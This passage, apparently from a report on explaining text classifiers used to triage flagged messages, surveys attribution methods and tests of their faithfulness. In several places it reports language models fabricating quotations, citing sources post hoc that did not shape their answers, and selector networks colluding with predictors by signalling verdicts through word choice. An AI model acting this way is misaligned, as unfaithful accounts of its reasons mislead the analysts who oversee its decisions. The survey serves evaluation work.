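Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read Is What You Classify*, use a different method to obtain continuous passages. Their post-hoc method, developed largely at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, leaves the classifier frozen and trains a second, smaller network to produce a mask, a value between 0 and 1 for each token. Each value multiplies its token's embedding, shrinking it without changing its direction, so a value of 0.25 weakens the token without removing it.

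The training loss has four terms. It rises when the classifier misclassifies the masked item, when the classifier is still confident after seeing only the text the mask hides, when the mask shows too much or too little, and when neighbouring tokens get very different mask values. The last term makes the mask select passages instead of scattered words.

Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA, but they hope to use it on text. The classifier assigned sequences of about 250 tokens to a superkingdom, phylum and genus. They trained the masking network on 239,391 sequences and tested it on about 103,600. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, however rare.

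| What the classifier received | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.65% |
| Masked sequence | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |

The mask evidently favours the tokens that matter, since inverting it ruins the accuracy, but it is not very selective. Its average value is 0.73, and 67% of the values are above 0.5. Each sequence has an average of 3.35 visible stretches of about 51 tokens, or about 172 of the 250 tokens, so an analyst would see two-thirds of a message highlighted. Berman and colleagues treat the average length of a single stretch, about 20% of a sequence, as a sign that the important portion is small, but that figure leaves out the other stretches.

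Rounding the mask causes more trouble. A screen that either colours a word or doesn't is showing the rounded mask, and when the classifier's input is masked this way, phylum accuracy falls from 95.5% to 52.6%. The faint tokens were evidently still useful to the classifier, so a faithful display would need to show them in lighter shades.

The method's clear advantage is speed. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three ranks. The masking network took under 16 hours to train and then produced masks for the entire test set in 20 minutes. At those rates, the invented queue of 1,079 flagged messages would take LIME nearly eight hours and the trained network about 12 seconds. Berman and colleagues argue that their passages are also easier to interpret than LIME's scattered tokens, but they give only one example and did not test readers.

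### Quotations from a language model

A large language model can classify an item from written instructions and return a quotation with the label. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that produce the answer and its citations in one pass from systems that draft the answer and then add citations. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often the citations are correct.

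When the model generates the label and the quotation together, it writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before. The quotation can therefore influence the label only if it comes first. Even then, the model still has the whole item in its input, including the sender field, unlike Lei and colleagues' predictor.

When a quotation is generated after classification, a second model call receives the item and its label and looks for a supporting passage. This works with any classifier, even one whose internals can't be inspected. But asking for evidence of relevance presupposes that some exists, and a capable model will usually return the most suspicious-looking sentence even from a harmless message.

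A second model call can be a useful check if it doesn't start from the first call's answer. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trial publications. For each value, a verifier reads the cited page and forms its own answer before comparing it with the extracted one. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values. The rest go to a person with a warning, along with values on which two extraction programs disagree. This queue held 15.6% of the values and 40% of the errors. All the programs ran on the same language model, so they may share some of its mistakes.

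### Catching invented quotations

Language models sometimes quote text that the item doesn't contain. An ordinary program can catch this by searching the item for the quoted string. If the program finds the string, it can highlight it there. If it doesn't, the model changed or invented the quote.

Models differ widely in how often they quote a source exactly. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 80% from GPT-5.4 and 42% from Mistral Small 4. Of 100 unmatched excerpts that people checked by hand, 37 differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases and 19 contained fabricated text.

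An exact match is therefore too strict for some purposes, and designers relax it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which deals with medical guidelines, ignores differences in capitals, spacing, quotation marks and dashes. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments on either side occur in the source in the same order. The ellipsis rule can let through a quotation with an invented meaning. For example, "Bring the package … to the embassy" would pass if the original message read, "Bring the package of nappies home. Then drive your mother to the embassy."

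Other tools accept any string that is similar enough to the source text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counted 7.7% of its model's quotations as invented when it required 80% similarity, and 6.1% at 70%. Most of these apparent inventions involved text describing tables and figures, and excluding that text lowered the rates to 1.4% and 0.6%. Similar strings can also have opposite meanings. "The shipment will leave on Thursday" is about 95% similar, character by character, to "The shipment will not leave on Thursday".

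*What Are the Facts?* (2025), on extracting facts from criminal judgments, describes a good remedy. Once the program locates the matching span, it replaces the model's version with the exact words of the source. The reader of the shipment message would then see the "not". For a translated intercept, the source is the translation.

The designer must also decide what happens to a flag when its quotation fails the check. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, downgrades a finding that a paper is not novel if the supporting quotation fails. In triage, that rule would remove items from the queue without notice. Ahuja and colleagues tried a comparable rule that dropped every value the verifier could not reproduce, and 53% of the dropped values were correct. It is safer to keep the flag and mark the quotation as unverified.

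A successful match shows that the quoted words are in the item, but not that they caused the decision, because the check only compares two strings. Any sentence copied from the item at random would pass. Suppose a language model flags the centrifuge message because of the watch-listed sender and quotes "The centrifuge shipment leaves tomorrow." The quotation is genuine, relevant and fit to cite in a report, yet the model might also have flagged an invoice for office chairs from the same person. To find out whether the quoted sentence affected the decision, someone has to change the input and run the model again.

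### Finding the source by removing it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to generate it. If a model misreads a sentence and bases its answer on it, that sentence caused the answer, even though there may be no source that supports it.

ContextCite works much like LIME, but it makes its altered copies by dropping whole sentences, each with probability 1/2. Before fitting the linear model, it takes the probability *p* that the model being explained would give its original answer and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The fit includes a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In triage, the answer to explain would be the label "relevant".

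Removing several sentences at once deals with repetition. Suppose two sentences in an email both mention the centrifuge, and the probability of "relevant" is 0.95 with both, 0.93 with either one and 0.10 with neither (invented figures). Removing one sentence at a time would suggest that neither matters, because the probability falls by only 0.4 on the converted scale. About a quarter of ContextCite's copies lack both sentences, so each gets a weight of about 2.6 on that scale, before the penalty shrinks it.

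Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 to 256 copies per answer on two small language models, using question-answering and summarising tasks. Even with 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single removals at identifying the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. Attention came close on one model and did badly on the other. For the queue of 1,079 messages, this range would require about 35,000 to 276,000 model runs, far fewer than LIME's 5.4 million, although running a language model takes more computation than running a simple classifier.

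Such a small number of copies is enough only when just a few sentences matter. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 copies for a text of 98 sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces answers through long conversations, notes that with 64 copies and a median of 77 sentences, many different sets of weights fit the results equally well. The penalty favors a set that gives weight to only a few sentences. If a flag depends on many weak hints across a long exchange, that set will leave some out.

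Later methods try to avoid the repeated runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) returns to attention weights, but the designer no longer has to choose among dozens or hundreds of attention heads. The method removes random parts of training texts, measures the effects, and learns a coefficient for how much to rely on each head. The score of a sentence in a new item is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient, so the model doesn't have to run again. The results were about as good as those from repeated removals. *OmniTrace* (2026) extends single-pass attribution to images, audio and video, which could matter for intercepted speech. The sources it found had 77–96% of the effect of those found by removing one source at a time, and more effect than the sources the models cited.

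All of these methods look for the cause within the supplied text. A language model may also flag an item because of something it learned in training, for instance that a company named in the message once sold centrifuge parts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts several methods to separate these two causes. One version removes each of *k* passages in turn, records how far the log-probability of the answer falls, and divides each fall by the total. A passage with a share of at least 1/*k* counts as support from the text, and a smaller share counts as the model's own knowledge. But the shares add up to 1, so at least one passage reaches 1/*k* whenever any removal lowers the probability. The method would therefore highlight a passage even for a flag that came almost entirely from the model's training.

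## What formal results say a highlight can show

More computation or a better baseline would reduce some of the errors described so far, but others would remain because a highlight gives each word a single number or colour, which can't express some reasons for a flag. These limits can be derived mathematically, without data.

### Two passages, either one enough

Suppose an email contains two passages, A and B, and a classifier flags any email that has at least one of them. It outputs 1 if it flags the email and 0 if it doesn't.

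The simplest test, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and records how far the output falls. If passages A and B can each trigger the flag alone, removing A leaves the output at 1, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0. B scores zero for the same reason. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this error with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so someone who hides one value at a time wrongly concludes that neither matters.

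Shapley values average over the two possible orders. A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is ½, and so is B's. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), which builds test cases of this kind, treats equal credit as the expected answer. (Štrumbelj and Kononenko get ⅛ each for "1 OR 1", because they compare it with random values, for which the answer is already 1 three-quarters of the time.)

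Equal credit also has a problem, which appears when we compare this either-or rule with a rule that needs both passages. A and B each receive the scores below.

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Output with this passage alone | 1 | 0 |

Under the either-or rule, where either passage alone is enough to trigger the flag, a leave-one-out display is blank. A reviewer would wrongly infer that the flag came from something else, perhaps the sender, or that it had no basis. A Shapley display colours both passages at half strength, which suggests that each supplies half the grounds for the flag. A reviewer who then finds that passage A is a harmless newspaper quotation may think that half the grounds are gone. In fact, the flag is still fully justified under the either-or rule, but not justified at all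 if both passages are needed.

Repetition also makes Shapley highlights fainter. If any one of *k* passages is enough on its own, each gets a score of 1/*k*. A code word that appears ten times would score 0.1 at each appearance, and a tool with a display threshold of 0.3 would highlight none of them.

Gradients can miss redundant evidence too, because they fall to zero once the output has levelled off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a method that avoids this by comparing the item with a reference input. But it does not settle how best to divide credit when a model takes a maximum, as MIL-BERT does when it scores an item by its strongest passage.

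Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation shows why the two rules get the same Shapley values. A feature's value is its effect alone plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. Under the either-or rule, each passage has an effect of 1 alone and the pair has an interaction of −1, so each passage gets 1 − ½ = ½. Under the rule that requires both, each passage has an effect of 0 alone and the interaction is +1, so each gets 0 + ½ = ½. A tool could show the interaction before dividing it, using a negative number for passages that duplicate each other and a positive one for passages that work only together. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) scores pairs in each direction and reports that undirected methods miss features that can replace one another. But an email with 200 different words has 19,900 pairs, so a screen could show only a few.

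### When a coloured word secures nothing

Shapley values can also give credit to a word that wasn't needed for the flag. Suppose a classifier flags a message if the sender is on a watch list, or if the text contains both "centrifuge" and "shipment". A sender on the list writes "centrifuge" but not "shipment". The sender alone guarantees the flag. Yet if each of the three features occurs independently in half of all messages, the Shapley values are 10/24 for the sender, 1/24 for "centrifuge" and −2/24 for the missing "shipment".

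*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows a worse error, in which a feature that belongs to no irreducible rule for the prediction can get a non-zero value while one that does belong to such a rule gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. "Relevant" has a strict meaning here, and a defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something else. In the example, "centrifuge" does make a flag more likely for a message from an unknown sender. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems requires more complexity, such as causal reasoning.

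A reviewer can learn more about why a classifier flagged a text from two scores per word than from one. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) score each word for necessity, which is how often the verdict changes when that word changes, and for sufficiency, which is how often the verdict stays the same when other words change. They replace words with fluent alternatives from a language model trained on neutral text, because deleting words often leaves text unlike anything the classifier normally receives.

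Their example is the sentence "I hate women". In a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is harmless. High sufficiency would suggest that the classifier flags innocent mentions. In triage, high sufficiency for "centrifuge" would likewise suggest that the queue may include messages from hospital laboratories.

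### Word order and missing words

Even two numbers per word can't express word order. "Karim paid Yusuf" and "Yusuf paid Karim" contain the same words. If a classifier is meant to flag payments to Yusuf, it should flag only the first, but colouring all three words wouldn't show the analyst that the flag depends on Yusuf receiving the money. The analyst can test whether the order mattered by swapping the names, running the classifier again and checking whether the flag disappears.

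The effect of a missing word is harder to display. A classifier that has learned that ordinary commercial messages mention an invoice may flag a message about a shipment partly because the word "invoice" is missing. Deleting words from the message can't reveal this. Some attribution methods do assign a value to the missing word. In the linear example from the section on scoring words, "invoice" had a weight of −0.8 and appeared in 20% of messages. In a message without it, its Shapley value relative to the collection is −0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.16, but the message contains no "invoice" to highlight.

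In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more general case, in which a model can treat one class as the default and choose it whenever it finds no evidence for the others. A tool that must highlight something will then mark words that have little to do with the decision. It would be better to list missing words on a separate line, such as "no invoice mentioned, +0.16", much as eli5 lists document length. The designer would have to limit the list, since a message lacks nearly every word in the vocabulary.

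### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer about a model from attributions alone. The limit applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output for the item minus an average or baseline output. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. The theorem also assumes that the features vary continuously and that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

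Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. They will have one rate of correct answers for cases where the score rises and another for cases where it falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose two classifiers score messages only by the hour they were sent. Both give a message sent at 22:00 a score of 2.0, and both have an average score of 0.5, so completeness requires an attribution of +1.5 for the hour in each case. One classifier's score rises until midnight, while the other's peaks at 21:00 and is falling by 22:00. Because the attribution is the same for both, an analyst can't tell from it whether a later message would look more suspicious. With many features, a rich class of models still includes models that behave differently near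 the item but have the same attributions, because differences elsewhere compensate.

Attributions alone are therefore not a reliable way to predict the effect of a small change, establish that a model ignores a feature in items similar to this one, or find a change that would clear the flag.

The result doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent, though it does cover times, durations and sums of money. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because there are then too few possible models. It also doesn't apply to the raw gradient, because the gradient is not complete and is by definition the slope at that point, but the gradient describes only a vanishingly small change. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that attributions mislead for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used tabular data and images, not text.

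One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model on suitably changed inputs. To find out whether a message would score higher if it were sent later, an analyst can change the hour to 23:00 and run the classifier once more, which gives an exact answer for that change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for group attributions, which supports scoring a phrase such as "centrifuge shipment" as a unit.

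### What one item reveals about the next

An auditor usually wants to learn how the classifier treats other items. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models enough to reduce their complexity. They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. By this definition, faithfulness is not enough, because an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but rules out no models.

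For a linear model, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may describe only a wiggle, so it is no longer informative. Similarly, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees in general.

Günther and colleagues conclude from proofs about tabular data that explanations of single items provide no tangible information about complex black-box models. That is too sweeping for an analyst who wants to check one flag. If deleting "centrifuge" clears the flag, the analyst has learned something about how the model treats that email, even if nothing follows about the next one. But the conclusion is a serious problem for an auditor who generalises from a handful of highlighted messages. Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could supply evidence that the model is simple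 or robust, or that the explanation holds for similar items.

Retraining also makes audits harder. If a device and a route nearly always occur together, one version of a classifier may rely on the device and an equally accurate retrained version on the route. A faithful ranking of the features must then differ between the two versions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, uses such cases to prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

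### A verdict passed through the choice of words

In Lei and colleagues' design, a predictor reads only the words that a selector keeps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the design still has these problems, because the selector can make the decision itself and pass it on to the predictor through its choice of words.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a minimal example. The selector keeps only the first word of an item in one class and only the last word of an item in the other. The predictor can then recover the class from the word's position, whatever the word is. Both networks meet their training goals, and the rationale is as short as possible.

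A nonsensical highlight would look suspicious, but a plausible one can also mislead. Suppose a message says "The centrifuge shipment leaves tomorrow. Invoice attached." and the selector also reads the sender field. It keeps "centrifuge" if the sender is on the watch list and "invoice" otherwise. The predictor flags the message when it receives "centrifuge". The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor read nothing else, yet the sender field determined the outcome. The same message from a sender who is not on the list would show "invoice" and get no flag.

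Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether such signalling was possible in practice. They trained a separate model to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For Lei and colleagues' design, its predictions were correct for 69% of film reviews (50% by chance) and 41% of news articles in four categories (25% by chance). On another task, it did no better than chance. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. Relevant words may tend to occur in different places in different classes. However, *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports collusion between selector and classifier in most cases with its network. Its experiments therefore used only saved versions of the model whose selections were in roughly the same places for both classes.

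*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes training the selector so that the words it leaves out can't reveal the class. This rules out a selector that keeps only the first or last word, because the rest of the text would still reveal the class. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that a selector could still keep all the real evidence and add one or two opening words as a signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* instead trains selectors for opposing classes against each other. A signal such as a comma or a full stop then no longer helps, because the opposing selector can copy it.

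Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to reverse the steps. The predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a passage, and the tool shows it only if the predictor reaches the same verdict from that passage alone. The selector can't influence the decision, since the predictor has already made it. The highlight shows only that the passage would be enough for the verdict, not everything the model used. In triage, the check must also remove the metadata, or a watch-listed sender could make any passage pass.

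The analyst can also ask why the model didn't choose a different class. In Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure, the user marks a passage that seems to support another class. If the model assigns that class to the passage alone, the tool searches for the shortest addition that restores the original verdict. For the email about valves, an analyst could mark a sentence that names a dairy as the buyer and see which words outweighed it. Jacovi and Goldberg applied an automated version to a business article about a fault in Siemens mobile phones, which a model had classed as science and technology. Without the title, the model classed it correctly. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title restored the mistake, so leave-one-out would probably have scored all three at zero.

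## Tests of whether highlights reflect the model

The formal results cover whole classes of models, so researchers have to test how well a highlight reflects one classifier. They have no list of the classifier's true reasons to check the highlight against. Instead, they change something, such as the network's internal weights, the text or the training data, and measure how the output responds.

### The dispute over attention weights

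The best-known argument about such tests, in 2019, concerned attention weights. Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they process a text word by word, so each word's representation also contains information about other words. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these representations, which determines the verdict. Many researchers coloured words by their attention weights and treated the result as an explanation.

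Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first tested this practice by comparing the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, so they agreed on just over two-thirds of word pairs, while random rankings would agree on half. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, τ was about 0.65 on both datasets.

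Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely altered the output. For many items, they also found weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same output. They concluded that a display of attention weights can't show which words were responsible for the output. The main exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change the output, probably because a few telltale words are enough to identify a positive case.

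Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights identify the representations that matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words those representations came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final step. In networks that attend to whole sentences, neither removing the most-attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the classification of 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset. When only one of the two removals changed the classification, it was usually the removal of the most-attended sentence, so the weights carried some information.

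They also removed representations in ranked order, starting from the top, until the verdict changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many items as ranking by attention did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

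Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had inserted weights from outside, separately for each item, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide an explanation without being the only one.

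They ran four experiments of their own:

- They forced the network to give every word equal attention. On one news dataset its F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention did almost nothing there, so they dropped that dataset and a similar one from the argument.
- They trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights differed so much between copies that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
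- They trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while using different attention. This worked on all four remaining datasets, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.
- They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews it had an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights.

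The last result shows that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on them, because the simple network is a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the alternatives they found should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a decision. The two sides ended up disagreeing less about the evidence than about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Attention weights might be adequate for finding the relevant part of a long report, but not for an audit.

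Later work has narrowed the claims a little. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention is more closely related to the importance of internal representations than to that of the input words, which supports the view that mixing causes much of the trouble. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train networks with alternative attention for question answering and inference. However, such alternatives do exist for classification, and triage is a classification task. Serrano and Smith caution that networks with many attention heads, like those in current language models, may behave differently from the ones they tested.

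### Deleting the highlight, then everything else

Tests that change the text work for any kind of highlight, including one from a sealed product. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and defined two measures of faithfulness. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its own verdict on item *x*, and *r* is the highlighted text, then

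comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the highlighted text is removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the highlighted text is kept, so lower values are better.

We can compute both measures for the invented message from a watch-listed sender, "The centrifuge shipment leaves tomorrow. Invoice attached." The linear classifier gave it a probability of 0.87. That falls to 0.21 without the word "centrifuge" and to 0.31 with that word alone. If the tool highlights only "centrifuge", comprehensiveness is therefore 0.87 − 0.21 = 0.66 and sufficiency is 0.87 − 0.31 = 0.56. The message would not be flagged without the word, but the word alone is not enough to get a message flagged.

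| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "centrifuge" | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| "centrifuge" and "shipment" | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| "centrifuge" and the sender | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| "invoice" | −0.07 | 0.86 |
| The whole message and the sender | 0.85 | 0 |

"Invoice" has a negative comprehensiveness because the model rates the message as more suspicious without it. The last row shows that a tool could easily score well by highlighting every word. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods using highlights of equal length. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in each method's ranking and average the results.

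Metadata can spoil the test in triage. Suppose the tester keeps only "centrifuge" from the text but forgets to remove the sender. The probability is then 0.69, and the sufficiency of "centrifuge" appears to be 0.18 instead of 0.56. The highlight looks much better than it is because the sender is on the watch list.

DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, gradients and attention on the same models. The table shows average comprehensiveness on three of their datasets.

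| Method | Film reviews | Checking claims | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Random words | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

LIME's lead may owe something to the design of the test, since LIME and comprehensiveness both depend on deleting text and watching the score.

Attention often agreed better than the other methods with the evidence that people had marked. The difference was greatest on reports of clinical trials, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement and the other methods scored no more than 0.016. Yet attention's comprehensiveness there was −0.002, about the same as for random words. The model's F1 was only 0.429, so one shouldn't read too much into the exact figures. Still, a reviewer would have found those highlights sensible even though deleting them made no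 difference to the verdict.

Neither measure is enough by itself. If the model uses a passage but another passage would be enough for the flag, the first passage scores zero on comprehensiveness, as it does on leave-one-out. Sufficiency would show that the passage can trigger the flag. But a passage can also score well on sufficiency because it resembles relevant text, even when the model flagged the item for its sender.

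### Text unlike anything in the training data

Deletion also makes scores harder to interpret, because a classifier learns from complete messages and a message reduced to the word "centrifuge" is unlike anything in its training data. The score may reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the missing evidence. For instance, if nearly all the very short messages in the training data were harmless automatic replies, the classifier might give any one-word message a low score, and even a perfect highlight would have poor sufficiency.

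Two repairs reduce the problem. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly chosen words, which show how much of a fall comes from deleting any words at all. After removing some attention weights, Serrano and Smith rescaled the rest, because otherwise the network's combined representation would have shrunk in a way it never did in training. Neither repair makes the altered text normal, and deleting the important words may well disturb a sentence more than deleting random ones.

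Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them, as Balkır and colleagues do with fluent alternatives from a language model. Replacing "centrifuge" with "furniture" in "The centrifuge shipment leaves tomorrow" produces an ordinary message. But the new word can also affect the model's output, so the tester has to choose it carefully. If the replacement were "reactor", the tester would learn little about how much "centrifuge" mattered.

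The most thorough fix is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-ranked words from both the training and test data, trains a new classifier, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new classifier is trained on texts with gaps, the gaps in the test data no longer differ from what it was trained on. DeYoung and colleagues kept the existing model, partly because they wanted measures that take little computation. ROAR requires training a new model for each combination of highlighting method and share of words removed.

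ROAR also retrains the classifier, so its scores may not reflect what the original model used. In the earlier case of a device and a route that nearly always occur together, a classifier retrained without the device would use the route and remain just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a highlight on the device, even if the original model had relied on it. ROAR measures how much information the highlighted features contain that the other features don't, which may be more useful to someone designing the next classifier than to someone checking a flag from this one.

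### Comparing methods with each other

If two tools highlight different words in the same message, the highlights can't both be complete accounts of the model's decision. Such disagreements are common. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods of explaining a network's classification of a short film review. The surname "eastwood" gets the highest score from one version of the gradient method, the lowest from LIME and from gradient times input, and a middling score from integrated gradients. An engineer who suspected that the network associated certain names with good reviews could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion.

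Bastings and colleagues found that a method's settings could also significantly affect its performance. They compared six versions of the gradient method, two of gradient times input and eight of integrated gradients. The versions differed in details such as how they combine the numbers in a word's embedding, whether they explain the score or the probability, and which baseline they use. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings a vendor used as well as which method.

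Measuring disagreement between methods can't show which one is right. Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, with an average τ more than 0.2 higher. This is a reason to distrust attention, though they don't treat either of the other methods as ground truth. Gradients and leave-one-out may agree partly because they share a weakness, since both tend to give low scores to redundant evidence.

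### Planting a cause and looking for it

Bastings and colleagues planted a shortcut, a simple rule that determines the label, in the training data. This told them in advance part of what each method should highlight, and they checked whether it did. Real classifiers learn such rules by accident. For instance, networks trained to judge film reviews have learned to largely ignore the rest of the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

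The planted rules used invented tokens that didn't occur in the original texts. In the simplest rule, one token meant a positive label and another a negative one. In the second rule, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the last, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, set the labels by the rule, and added these copies to the original data, enlarging it by 20%. For the two more complex rules, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the network wouldn't treat every text with an invented token as a special case.

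Before testing any highlights, the researchers checked that the networks had learned the planted rules. On artificial texts whose labels depended entirely on a planted rule, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. Nothing else in the artificial texts predicted the label, so the planted tokens had to be the main cause of the verdicts on them.

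They scored the methods by how many planted tokens ranked near the top, and by how far down the ranking the last one appeared. If a rule has two tokens and a method ranks them first and ninth, half of them are in the top two, and a reader would need to see nine highlighted words to get both. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did badly even on simple rules. A method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT, a widely used language model.

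An agency could run the same test on metadata. It might invent a device number, add it to copies of training messages labelled relevant, train a separate classifier on them and see whether the tool marks the device field. A tool that can colour only text would fail, and it is useful for the agency to know this before buying it.

Passing is weaker evidence. A planted rule is simple and decisive, whereas a real flag may depend on a dozen weak hints. The test also gives full marks for highlighting both tokens of an ordered pair, even though the highlights don't show that the order mattered. And because someone has to think of a rule before planting it, the test can't show what a deployed classifier has learned without anyone's knowledge.

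### What a language model offers as its reason

A language model can supply its own highlight by quoting a passage, listing the decisive words or describing what would have changed its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) explains why these self-explanations are hard to check. There is no true explanation to compare them with, and gradient methods are nearly impossible to use on the largest models because of their size and because many are kept secret. Researchers mostly have to change the input and observe the output.

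In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite their sources. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it can still be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from its training and then attached a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This shows that citations with no influence on the answer occur in practice, but 57% is their highest figure, not an average, and the rate could be quite different for flags on messages than for answers to questions.

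In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used self-consistency checks, which treat an explanation as a prediction about the model's behaviour and test whether it comes true. They applied the checks to counterfactual explanations (an edited text that should get a different answer), feature attributions (a list of important words) and redactions (a copy of the text with the important words blanked out).

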